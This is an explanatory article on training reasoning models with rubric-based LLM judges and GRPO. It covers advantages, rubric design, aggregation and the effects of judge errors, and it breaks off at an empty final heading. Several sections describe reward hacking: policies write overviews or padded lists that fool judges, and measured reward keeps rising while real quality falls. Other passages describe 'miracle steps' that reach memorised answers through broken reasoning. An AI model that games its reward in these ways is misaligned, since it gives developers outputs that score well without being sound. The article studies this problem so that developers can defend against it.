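# Training models to reason with rubrics and LLM judges: how the judge's ability limits what is learned

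## How reinforcement learning uses a judge's score

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it is the main method behind models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A mechanical check can supply the reward for a sum or a computer program, but no such check exists for a treatment plan, an essay or a mathematical proof in ordinary prose. For these, developers now often take the reward from a second language model, which compares the answer with a written list of requirements.

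### From rewards to updates

The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is one complete output that it samples for a prompt, usually a reasoning trace and a final answer. Because sampling involves chance, rollouts for the same question can differ, with some better than others, and the training algorithm uses those differences in quality. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a family of reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes sampling 16 rollouts per question, with 32 questions and therefore 512 rollouts in each training step.

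DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the policy samples G rollouts for one prompt and they receive the rewards r₁, …, r_G. The advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward turns an absolute score into a comparison. A rollout has a positive advantage if its reward is above the mean and a negative advantage if it is below. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead compares the reward with a prediction from a separate network, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that memory and computation by using the group mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then puts prompts with widely and narrowly spread rewards on the same scale. If all the rewards in a group are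 equal, the standard deviation is zero, so the version of the formula in *OR Else* (2026) includes a small positive constant to prevent division by zero. Every advantage in such a group is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative advantage, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. To keep the policy from changing too fast, clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability far from its value at the time of sampling, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model. The policy then samples new rollouts, and the process repeats.

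Dividing by the standard deviation favours questions on which the rollouts mostly agree. With rewards of 0 and 1, the only correct rollout among sixteen has an advantage of about 3.9, while each of eight correct ones has an advantage of 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a trade-off, because dropping the division reduces the weight on hard questions that the policy has only just begun to solve, and those may be the ones worth learning from. Graded scores add another problem, since a group whose rewards differ by hundredths can produce advantages as large as one whose rewards differ by half the scale.

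A reward that every rollout in a group receives equally has no effect on the update. Adding a constant c to every reward also raises the mean by c, so the numerator and the standard deviation don't change. For example, DeepSeek gave a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Once every rollout in a group does this, the format reward no longer influences the update. The group's overall quality doesn't influence it either, so if all sixteen rollouts are poor, GRPO will still make the best of them more likely.

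### What a rule can check

The formula does not depend on where the rewards come from. In *DeepSeekMath*, they came from a trained reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, replaced the reward model with a verification function and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the simplest case, described for GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a rollout gets an outcome reward of 1 if its final answer is equivalent to the answer key and 0 otherwise. For code, test cases replace the answer key. This method can be very effective. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with only rule-checked rewards for correctness and format, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

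Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the property that makes RLVR's rewards reliable also limits them to tasks with clean, automatically checkable outcomes. DeepSeek found no dependable reward for writing, so it used human-annotated examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. RLVR covers only part of mathematics, because a final number is easy to compare with an answer key but a proof is not. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a language model to check proofs, then added a check on that model because it had been reporting faults that did not exist.

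A correct answer also does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model picks the right option, but its reasoning trace describes the first pair as a north pole facing a south pole, which would attract. The picture shows two south poles, which repel. An outcome reward gives this rollout full credit. Since every token carries the same advantage, an update that makes the right option more likely also makes the misreading more likely.

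Correct answers reached through mistaken reasoning are not rare, at least in questions with pictures. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports a manual check of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images. Researchers read the reasoning in 100 correctly answered samples from each of six benchmarks and found mistakes on all six. The rate may well be lower when the model has to produce a number or a formula, because those are harder to guess than one of four options. *FaithRL* (2026) describes both lucky guesses and the opposite error, in which a rollout's reasoning is faithful to the evidence but its final answer is wrong because of a slip in calculation. Training on outcomes alone discourages the good steps in those rollouts along with the slip.

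*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether reasoning improves as outcome rewards raise accuracy. It measured how far the trace lets a reader verify the answer and how far the answer causally depends on the trace. Training with outcome rewards did not reliably improve either measure. In one geometry problem, the trace at first explained that the orthocentre of a triangle is the point where the altitudes meet, and what an altitude is. By the end of training, an instruction to use the orthocentre formula had replaced this explanation. The researchers also tried adding each measure to the outcome reward, and for the verifiability measure they used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the traces during training. Rewards meant to cover the reasoning itself tend to rely on a language model to assess it.

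### The judge and the rubric

The judge is the language model that assesses rollouts. If it is asked only how good an answer is, it has to decide what counts as good. A rubric specifies this instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. Usually each criterion has a weight, the judge marks it as met or not met, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. The criteria come from a rubric generator, which can be a human expert but is more often another language model.

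Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from medicine. A man of 50 who weighs 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, with a blood pH of 7.05 and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq and then recommends only about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, among them these four:

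| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid the complications of rapid overcorrection | Important | 4 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis and calls for caution | Optional | 2 |

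An answer key would contain only the second line. The other lines give credit for steps toward the dose, so a rubric can reward reasoning that an outcome reward ignores. However, it can only score the steps that the rollout states, and the policy may not have used those steps to arrive at the dose. Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR can be treated as a rubric with a single criterion that a rule can check.

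Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without expertise in the field. In this example, writing the rubric took medical knowledge, but checking whether a text contains "150 mEq" takes none. For their medical prompts, they gave GPT-4o the reference answers and had it write the rubrics, then used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The third criterion is harder to apply, because the judge must tell a real explanation of partial correction from a sentence that merely contains the right words. A judge that knows little about acidosis may not be able to do this.

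### Where rubric rewards come from

Wolfe traces rubrics to no single paper and describes a slow transition in which the prompts for judges grew more detailed. The main parts existed before 2025. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with AI feedback. A model compared two answers against a written principle, and a preference model trained on these comparisons supplied the reward. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as judge for evaluation only, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Criteria written for each prompt became a training signal in July 2025. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had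 a model write a checklist of yes/no questions for each of 130,000 instructions. They sampled pairs of answers in advance, scored them against the checklist with a judge and, where possible, small programs, and trained the policy to prefer the better answer of each pair. In the same month, Gunjal and colleagues used the rubric during reinforcement learning, where the policy samples 16 new rollouts per prompt, the judge scores them and GRPO updates the policy.

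Their best variant beat a policy trained on a judge's plain 1–10 score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. This figure may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned that model's preferences would score well on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, is less open to this doubt but smaller, at up to 7%.

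### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. It requires no intention from the policy. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a flaw in the scoring is easier to find than a better answer, training will reinforce responses that exploit the flaw. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that policies sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. Such an overview could apparently satisfy the judge's checklist. They then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and contain no off-topic material.

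Because of this danger, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks. It used them for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that longer training on such rewards may lead to hacking. Rules are harder to exploit than a model's opinion, but they can still be exploited. In the magnet example, the rule measures only the final choice, while the developers wanted the model to reason about the physics.

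Judges give a policy more ways to earn reward without improving its answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges. But the experiment tested only one trick and involved no training. A policy that samples thousands of rollouts against one judge has far more chances to find a weakness of this kind.

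The effect of a judge's mistakes on the policy depends partly on how they vary within a group of rollouts. If the judge marks a criterion as met for every rollout in a group, deservedly or not, the mark cancels out of the advantage and the policy learns nothing about that criterion. Random mistakes make the updates noisier without pushing them in any particular direction. The damaging mistakes are those that depend on a feature of the text, such as padding or a confident tone, because rollouts with that feature then score above the rest of their group and the update makes the feature more common. Finding out how large this effect is in practice, and how much a better judge would help, requires changing the judge, keeping the rest of the training fixed and comparing the resulting policies.

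## Writing the rubric

A judge that follows a rubric can reward only what the rubric contains, so some errors in the reward come from the rubric, whatever the judge's ability. Whoever sets up the training has to choose who writes the criteria, what the writer sees beforehand, how many criteria to ask for, how to weight them and whether to list faults as well as merits. What the writer sees has made the largest difference in experiments so far.

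### The Rubrics as Rewards pipeline

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer, and picked the science prompts to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond. For science, they generated the rubrics with o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, instead of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed both models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, each a single sentence with a numerical weight and one of four labels. An essential criterion covers a fact or safety check that a valid answer must include, an important one covers key reasoning, an optional one covers style or extra depth, and a pitfall describes a common mistake. The models wrote 7.5 criteria per prompt on average, near the bottom of the range.

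The policy, an open model called Qwen2.5-7B, then trained on these rubrics for 300 steps. In the most successful variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. This variant produced the gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond described earlier. Another variant used the same four criteria for every prompt, roughly that the answer be correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse, and Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that miss what a particular prompt requires.

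The comparison with a plain judge changes two things at once, because the rubrics also contained information from the reference answers. To separate the two effects, Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written criteria, and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
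| Reference answer only | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score by about eight points, and a rubric based on the reference answer raised it by twelve. Gunjal and colleagues describe their weakest rubric variant as significantly better than a judge with a reference answer, but a lead of 0.3 points does not support that. The noise may be larger than this lead, since rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

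### Who writes the criteria, and from what

By that standard, the physicians and the model wrote equally useful rubrics. This is a little surprising, since HealthBench grades answers with physicians' criteria, which should favour a policy trained on such criteria. The reference answers probably supplied the clinical knowledge in the model's rubrics. When o3-mini wrote rubrics without them, the score dropped from 35.9% to 32.4%. That 3.5-point drop is larger than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of six models that wrote without reference answers (34.2% for GPT-4o and 31.1% for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters). A developer who has reference answers should therefore show them to the rubric generator before paying for a better generator.

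Detailed criteria should also make the judge's work easier, and Gunjal and colleagues tested whether small judges benefit. They took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers and had OpenAI's o3 model write a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with a generality. Judges of several sizes then scored both versions. With a rubric, every judge more often gave the approved answer the higher score, and the smallest judges improved most. The test may have been easy, because if the rubrics came from the approved answers, the details that o3 removed would often have been criteria. However, rubrics written without a reference answer also helped.

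In training, rubrics also helped most with the weakest judge, but the benefit did not shrink steadily as the judges got stronger. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. The scores were 25.0% and 24.9% with a 14-billion-parameter judge, and 27.9% and 25.3% with GPT-4o-mini.

### When a rubric is worse than none

Rubrics can also make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which tests judges on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Without a rubric, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 55.6% of pairs. When it judged with a rubric it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, which is worse than guessing. Llama-3.1-405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. Both models also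 lost more than ten percentage points on a larger set of human preferences.

Shen and colleagues suspect that generic criteria add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, since they count an answer as better only if its weighted total is higher, and two competent answers can easily meet the same generic criteria.

This seems to conflict with the HealthBench experiment, where rubrics written without reference answers helped, but two differences may explain it. First, the JudgeBench answers all came from one strong model and may be hard to tell apart, while the rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter policy probably differ in more obvious ways. Second, Gunjal and colleagues' judge gave an overall score after reading the rubric, so it could make up for a bad criterion. In Shen and colleagues' method, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula combines the results into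 a score.

Showing the rubric generator eight sample answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 66.8%, well above its accuracy without a rubric. On the human preferences, however, its accuracy was only 64.7%, compared with 67.1% without a rubric. Llama remained slightly below its baseline on both sets.

Shen and colleagues' method, recursive rubric decomposition, makes fuller use of the samples. The generator writes initial criteria from the prompt and eight answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the generator splits it into narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that overlap with others, and another removes criteria that favour answers from Llama3-8B, a much weaker model, over GPT-4o's. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. With these rubrics, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench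 and 73.7% on the human preferences.

The comparison with a weaker model only roughly checks whether a criterion favors better answers. Shen and colleagues recommend removing or replacing it where people may prefer caution or brevity to the stronger model's style. The quality of the samples matters more. When GPT-4o was given only its own answers, JudgeBench accuracy was eleven points lower, at 62.3%. With a mixture of its own and Llama-8B's answers, accuracy was 60.3%.

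In training, the advantage of decomposed rubrics was smaller than the reward curves suggest. Shen and colleagues report that the reward of the policy Qwen3-4B rose by 150–160% with their decomposed rubrics and by only 10–20% with simpler ones. But each reward came from a different set of rubrics, so the two figures can't be compared directly. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test of general abilities, the policy scored 82.8% after training on decomposed rubrics and 79.2% after training on simpler rubrics written with sample answers. For another policy, Llama3.1-8B, training on the simpler rubrics lowered the safety score from 70.1% to 61.0%, whereas training with a judge that had no rubric left it almost unchanged at 70.8%. Perhaps the simpler rubrics contained little about safety, so the policy could become less safe without losing reward.

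### Number, weights and faults

Decomposition increased the average JudgeBench rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. More criteria help only if they add information, and Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that the weighted total favours the wrong answer. In the simplest case, there are m equally weighted criteria. Each leans towards the better answer by an amount μ, its verdict has noise with variance σ², and the noise of any two criteria has correlation ρ. Then

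$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction is the effective number of independent criteria. If ρ is 0.2, seven criteria count as 3.2 independent ones and twenty count as 4.2, and the total never exceeds 5 however many are added. The formula also requires μ to be positive, so a criterion that favours worse answers has to be removed, even if it sounds relevant.

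Cutting a rubric to its essential criteria also seems to lower scores. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench tests, policies scored 34.9% with essential criteria alone and 37.2% with the full rubric.

The choice of weights has had a fairly small effect. Shen and colleagues use unlabelled answers to estimate which criteria tend to receive the same verdict, then adjust the weights so that these overlapping criteria do not dominate the total. This method scored 73.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 72.4% for weights chosen by a language model and 70.0% for equal weights. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. That difference may be noise, but it gives no reason to spend much effort on labels.

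Listing pitfalls in the rubric made no difference in the same experiment, where the score was 37.2% with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The wording may also be to blame. Their prompt asks for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention", so an answer can meet such a criterion by leaving something out, while it meets every other criterion by doing something well, and a judge could easily confuse the two.

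### Separating excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its rollouts meet the basic criteria, and the reward depends increasingly on how the judge ranks good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors here do the most harm. They start from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If π₀ is the original policy, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

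$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because the reward is in the exponent, most of the probability moves to the highest-scoring answers. If the rewards of the original policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Zhang and colleagues assume, and β is 0.1, then after training the answers in the top tenth by reward make up 63% of the output and those in the bottom half less than 1%. Ranking a good answer above an excellent one therefore affects most of what the policy writes, while ranking a terrible answer above a bad one hardly matters because the policy will rarely write either.

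Zhang and colleagues calculated how different errors in the reward affect the results of training. If the reward reverses the order of the best answers, results can look acceptable while the policy is close to the original model, then collapse as it moves away. If the reward ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, results still come close to the optimum after the policy has moved moderately far. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimal policy and that errors only change the order of answers. Real training satisfies neither assumption exactly, but the importance of ranking the best answers correctly does not depend on the precise numbers.

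The policy rarely produces excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt. It then compares the two candidate answers that score highest under this rubric and adds or rewrites criteria based on what distinguishes them. The next round starts from the revised rubric.

One of their prompts describes a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both diagnosed cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging. GPT-4.1 added a criterion for urgent imaging and made other revisions to the rubric, after which the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

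For medical prompts, Zhang and colleagues compared the trained policy with Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. The policy won 21.7% of comparisons after training on the initial rubrics. Refining the rubrics once with a pair of answers from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite raised the win rate only to 22.4%, while using a pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 26.5%. Refining them four times with answers from 16 models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and decided the comparisons, so its preferences may have inflated the win rates. However, the HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

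Better criteria delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With the initial rubrics, the win rate began to fall after about 60 training steps while the reward kept rising. With the most refined rubrics, this happened after about 160 steps. Those rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference in only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

Demanding criteria also have a drawback that the theory leaves out. Early in training, it may be that no rollout in a group meets them, and then they add nothing to any rollout's advantage. Zhang and colleagues' prompt suggests that a model should fail about half of the criteria. As the policy improves, it will fail fewer of them, which is a reason to rewrite the criteria during training.

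### Rewarding the steps in mathematics

Rubrics can also penalise invalid derivations that end in the correct answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe solutions whose derivation breaks down just before the correct result appears. In one example, the model solves a wrong equation, obtains x = −827, and then continues with the correct value, x = 73. They call such jumps miracle steps and suspect that the model has partly memorised the answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning had led to the correct answer.

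Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem. The prompt included a worked example for a proof that four points form a square. It gave one of the ten points for stating a strategy, six for establishing the necessary properties and three for connecting them to the conclusion. Criteria had to accept any valid method and describe observable actions, such as stating that two slopes are negative reciprocals. The prompt ruled out terms like "rigor" and "clear thinking". They gave Gemini no reference solution or sample answers, but the instructions drew on a catalogue of six flaws that human annotators had checked. For example, a rubric guards against miracle steps by requiring an explicit link between one step and the next. Mang and colleagues then dropped the problems that Gemini itself got wrong, which left about 9,000 of 10,000.

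A small judge, trained to reproduce Gemini's scores, then graded each rollout from 0 to 10, and this grade replaced the outcome reward. The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On the 2024 AIME, it was 26.7% after training with outcome rewards and 62.6% with rubric rewards. When only final answers counted, the figures were about 58% and 84%. These figures measure what the policy can produce at least occasionally in 1,024 attempts, but the rubric-trained policy also scored higher with fewer attempts and on three other benchmarks.

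Solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Solutions that ignored a precondition, for instance by dividing by x without ruling out zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed derivations. These counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Training on rubric scores probably produces more such solutions, including some that are flawed, so the true fall in miracle steps may be smaller than 71%.

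Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for training the judge and checked the results, so its blind spots could affect the whole study. It accepted only nine of the 304 solutions that human annotators considered flawed, which is reassuring about that one type of error. Mang and colleagues did not train a policy on Gemini's scores without rubrics, so it is unclear how much the rubrics contributed.

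### A checklist for a usable criterion

- It fits the particular prompt. Four fixed criteria did worse in medicine and science than rubrics written for each prompt.
- It contains the facts that the judge needs. Zhang and colleagues prefer "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" to a criterion that omits the name, and explicit criteria helped the smallest judge most.
- It separates good answers from one another. Splitting criteria that more than two of eight samples met was part of the method that took GPT-4o to 73.3% on JudgeBench.
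- It favours the better answer. Developers should try it on answers of known quality, because rubrics written from the prompt alone pushed GPT-4o below chance.
- It checks one thing that no other criterion checks. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty criteria are worth about four independent ones.
- Meeting it always makes the answer better. Pitfalls that an answer could meet by omitting something added nothing on HealthBench.
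- For reasoning, it requires a visible link between steps and accepts any valid method. Rubrics of this kind accompanied the fall in miracle steps from 175 to 50.

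## Turning a judge's verdicts into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each rollout, but a judge with a rubric can give a separate verdict on every criterion. A developer can add up the verdicts with a fixed formula or ask the judge for one overall rating. This choice changes how the judge's mistakes affect the policy.

### A formula or an overall rating

Adding up the verdicts is called explicit aggregation. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and let g_k be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

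$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rollout's reward is the sum of the weights of the merits it has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of the rubric. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

The reversal in the second sum only works if every criterion with a negative weight describes a fault. Two of Gunjal and colleagues' published rubrics are inconsistent on this. The bicarbonate pitfall has the "Does not mention" wording described earlier, so an answer that meets it has a fault. In a rubric about the solubility of boric acid, the pitfall says the answer must not misapply a rule for ionic compounds, so an answer that meets it has avoided a fault. Both have a weight of −1, so the formula would score the first correctly but reward answers that make the mistake in the second. A safer method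 is to have the rubric generator label each new criterion as a merit or a fault and to reverse only the faults, as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* does (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt x, the answer y and all the criteria c₁, …, c_K with their importance labels, and returns a single rating:

$$R = f_{\text{judge}}(x, y, \{c_1, \dots, c_K\})$$

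The 1–10 score in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful variant, rescaled to between 0 and 1, is a reward of this kind. It requires no numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact, which a weighted sum cannot do. Gunjal and colleagues' explicit variant uses a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With these weights, an answer to the bicarbonate question that recommended 400 mEq instead of about 150, but did well on all six other criteria, would score 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. A judge that gives an overall rating can treat the dangerous dose as decisive, if it recognises the danger.

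So implicit aggregation relies more on the judge's ability. It also leaves no record of verdicts on individual criteria, so a developer who sees an undeserved 8 out of 10 can't tell which criterion the judge got wrong. And with only ten possible ratings for sixteen rollouts, some rollouts will tie even if their quality differs.

Gunjal and colleagues leave the choice to the developer, despite the success of their implicit variant. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but potentially brittle. Their comparison used one small judge and one set of hand-picked weights, so it doesn't show that a single rating is better in general. Developers who want to check the judge during training have a strong reason to prefer separate verdicts.

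### One false credit in a group of four

Because GRPO compares rollouts with one another, a mistake in judging one rollout changes the advantages of the others. Suppose a rubric has four criteria, weighted 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the policy samples four rollouts. Suppose also that the judge wrongly credits the worst rollout, D, with meeting the first two criteria.

| Rollout | Criteria it really meets | True reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage |
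|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First, second, fourth | 0.8 | +1.34 | 0.8 | +0.65 |
| B | First, third | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.39 |
| C | Second, fourth | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.4 | −1.43 |
| D | Third | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.9 | +1.17 |

The update now reinforces D, the worst rollout, the most and discourages B, the second best. The judge scored A, B and C correctly, but it wrongly gave D credit, which raised the group's mean from 0.5 to 0.675, above B's score.

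A judge's error distorts the other rollouts' advantages less in a larger group. With sixteen rollouts, four of each kind, and the same error on one D rollout, the B rollouts would keep a positive advantage (+0.25). The falsely credited rollout would still have the highest advantage, +1.56, but it would be only one of sixteen contributions to the update.

An error that raises all four rewards equally does not change the advantages. If the judge credited every rollout with a fifth criterion that none of them meets, the advantages would still be +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

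However, giving every rollout the same verdict can be harmful. If the judge credits all four with the first criterion, which only A and B meet, the rewards become 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Because the identical verdicts cancel, A and B gain nothing over C and D by meeting the criterion, and the update reinforces C as strongly as A.

One error per group may be an underestimate. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges gave false credit on 4% to 37% of criteria, marking them as met when stronger judges rejected them. Even at 4%, a group of eight rollouts with five criteria each would contain an average of 1.6 false credits.

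### Adding the rubric reward to the outcome reward

Where an answer key exists, developers can use the rubric to assess the reasoning and still check the final answer by rule. Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a rubric score, but it is also possible to add the two. Yu and colleagues did this for a model with 7 billion parameters that answers multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. Their reward is

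$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + \gamma\,R_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The accuracy and format terms are 0 or 1, the rubric term lies between 0 and 1, and the length term falls as the reasoning trace gets longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria, replaced some during training, and judged the rollouts. Yu and colleagues varied the rubric weight γ, kept δ at 0.15, and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. MMAR has 1,000 questions about recordings from real-world videos, MMAU has 1,000 about speech, sound and music, and MMSU has 5,000 about spoken language.

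| Rubric weight γ | MMAR | MMAU | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 62.2% | 75.2% | 63.1% |
| 0.1 | 62.8% | 77.1% | 63.7% |
| 0.3 | 64.9% | 77.3% | 64.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 78.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.7 | 63.4% | 77.7% | 66.1% |
| 0.9 | 64.1% | 77.8% | 64.8% |

Every weight Yu and colleagues tried gave better results than the outcome reward alone on all three benchmarks. They attribute the decline at weights above 0.5 to the shrinking share of the accuracy reward, which means the policy increasingly learns to satisfy the criteria instead of finding the correct answer.

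The reward formula partly supports this explanation. Ignoring length, a wrong answer in the right format with a perfect rubric score earns 0.1 + γ, while a correct answer that meets no criteria earns 1.0. The two tie when γ is 0.9. At 0.7, a correct answer still always earns more than a wrong one, yet MMAR accuracy had already dropped, so wrong answers that outscore correct ones cannot be the whole reason. The drop may also be partly noise. The gap between 65.8% and 64.1% is 17 questions, accuracy on MMAR was higher at 0.9 than at 0.7, and accuracy on MMSU peaked at 0.7. The results are much clearer evidence for using a rubric reward than for a weight of exactly 0.5. Yu and colleagues also chose that weight using scores on the same benchmarks as their main results, which probably inflates those results slightly.

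The sweep also changes the balance between the rubric and the length term. At a γ of 0.1, meeting a criterion that weighs 0.3 adds 0.03 to the reward, but writing 100 more tokens to meet it subtracts about 0.06. At 0.5, meeting the same criterion adds 0.15, which is more than the length penalty. Part of the improvement between those two weights may therefore come from letting the policy write more. The first row of the table has no length term, so it differs from the other rows in more than the rubric weight.

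A small rubric weight also gives less protection against a poor judge than it seems to. When all the rollouts in a group are correct, or all are wrong, the accuracy reward cancels out of the advantage. If only the rubric scores differ, dividing by the standard deviation removes the rubric weight γ too, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same advantages as a weight of 0.9. In such groups the judge's scores determine the whole update, apart from any effect of length. As the policy improves, more groups are likely to be entirely correct.

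### Rewarding individual steps

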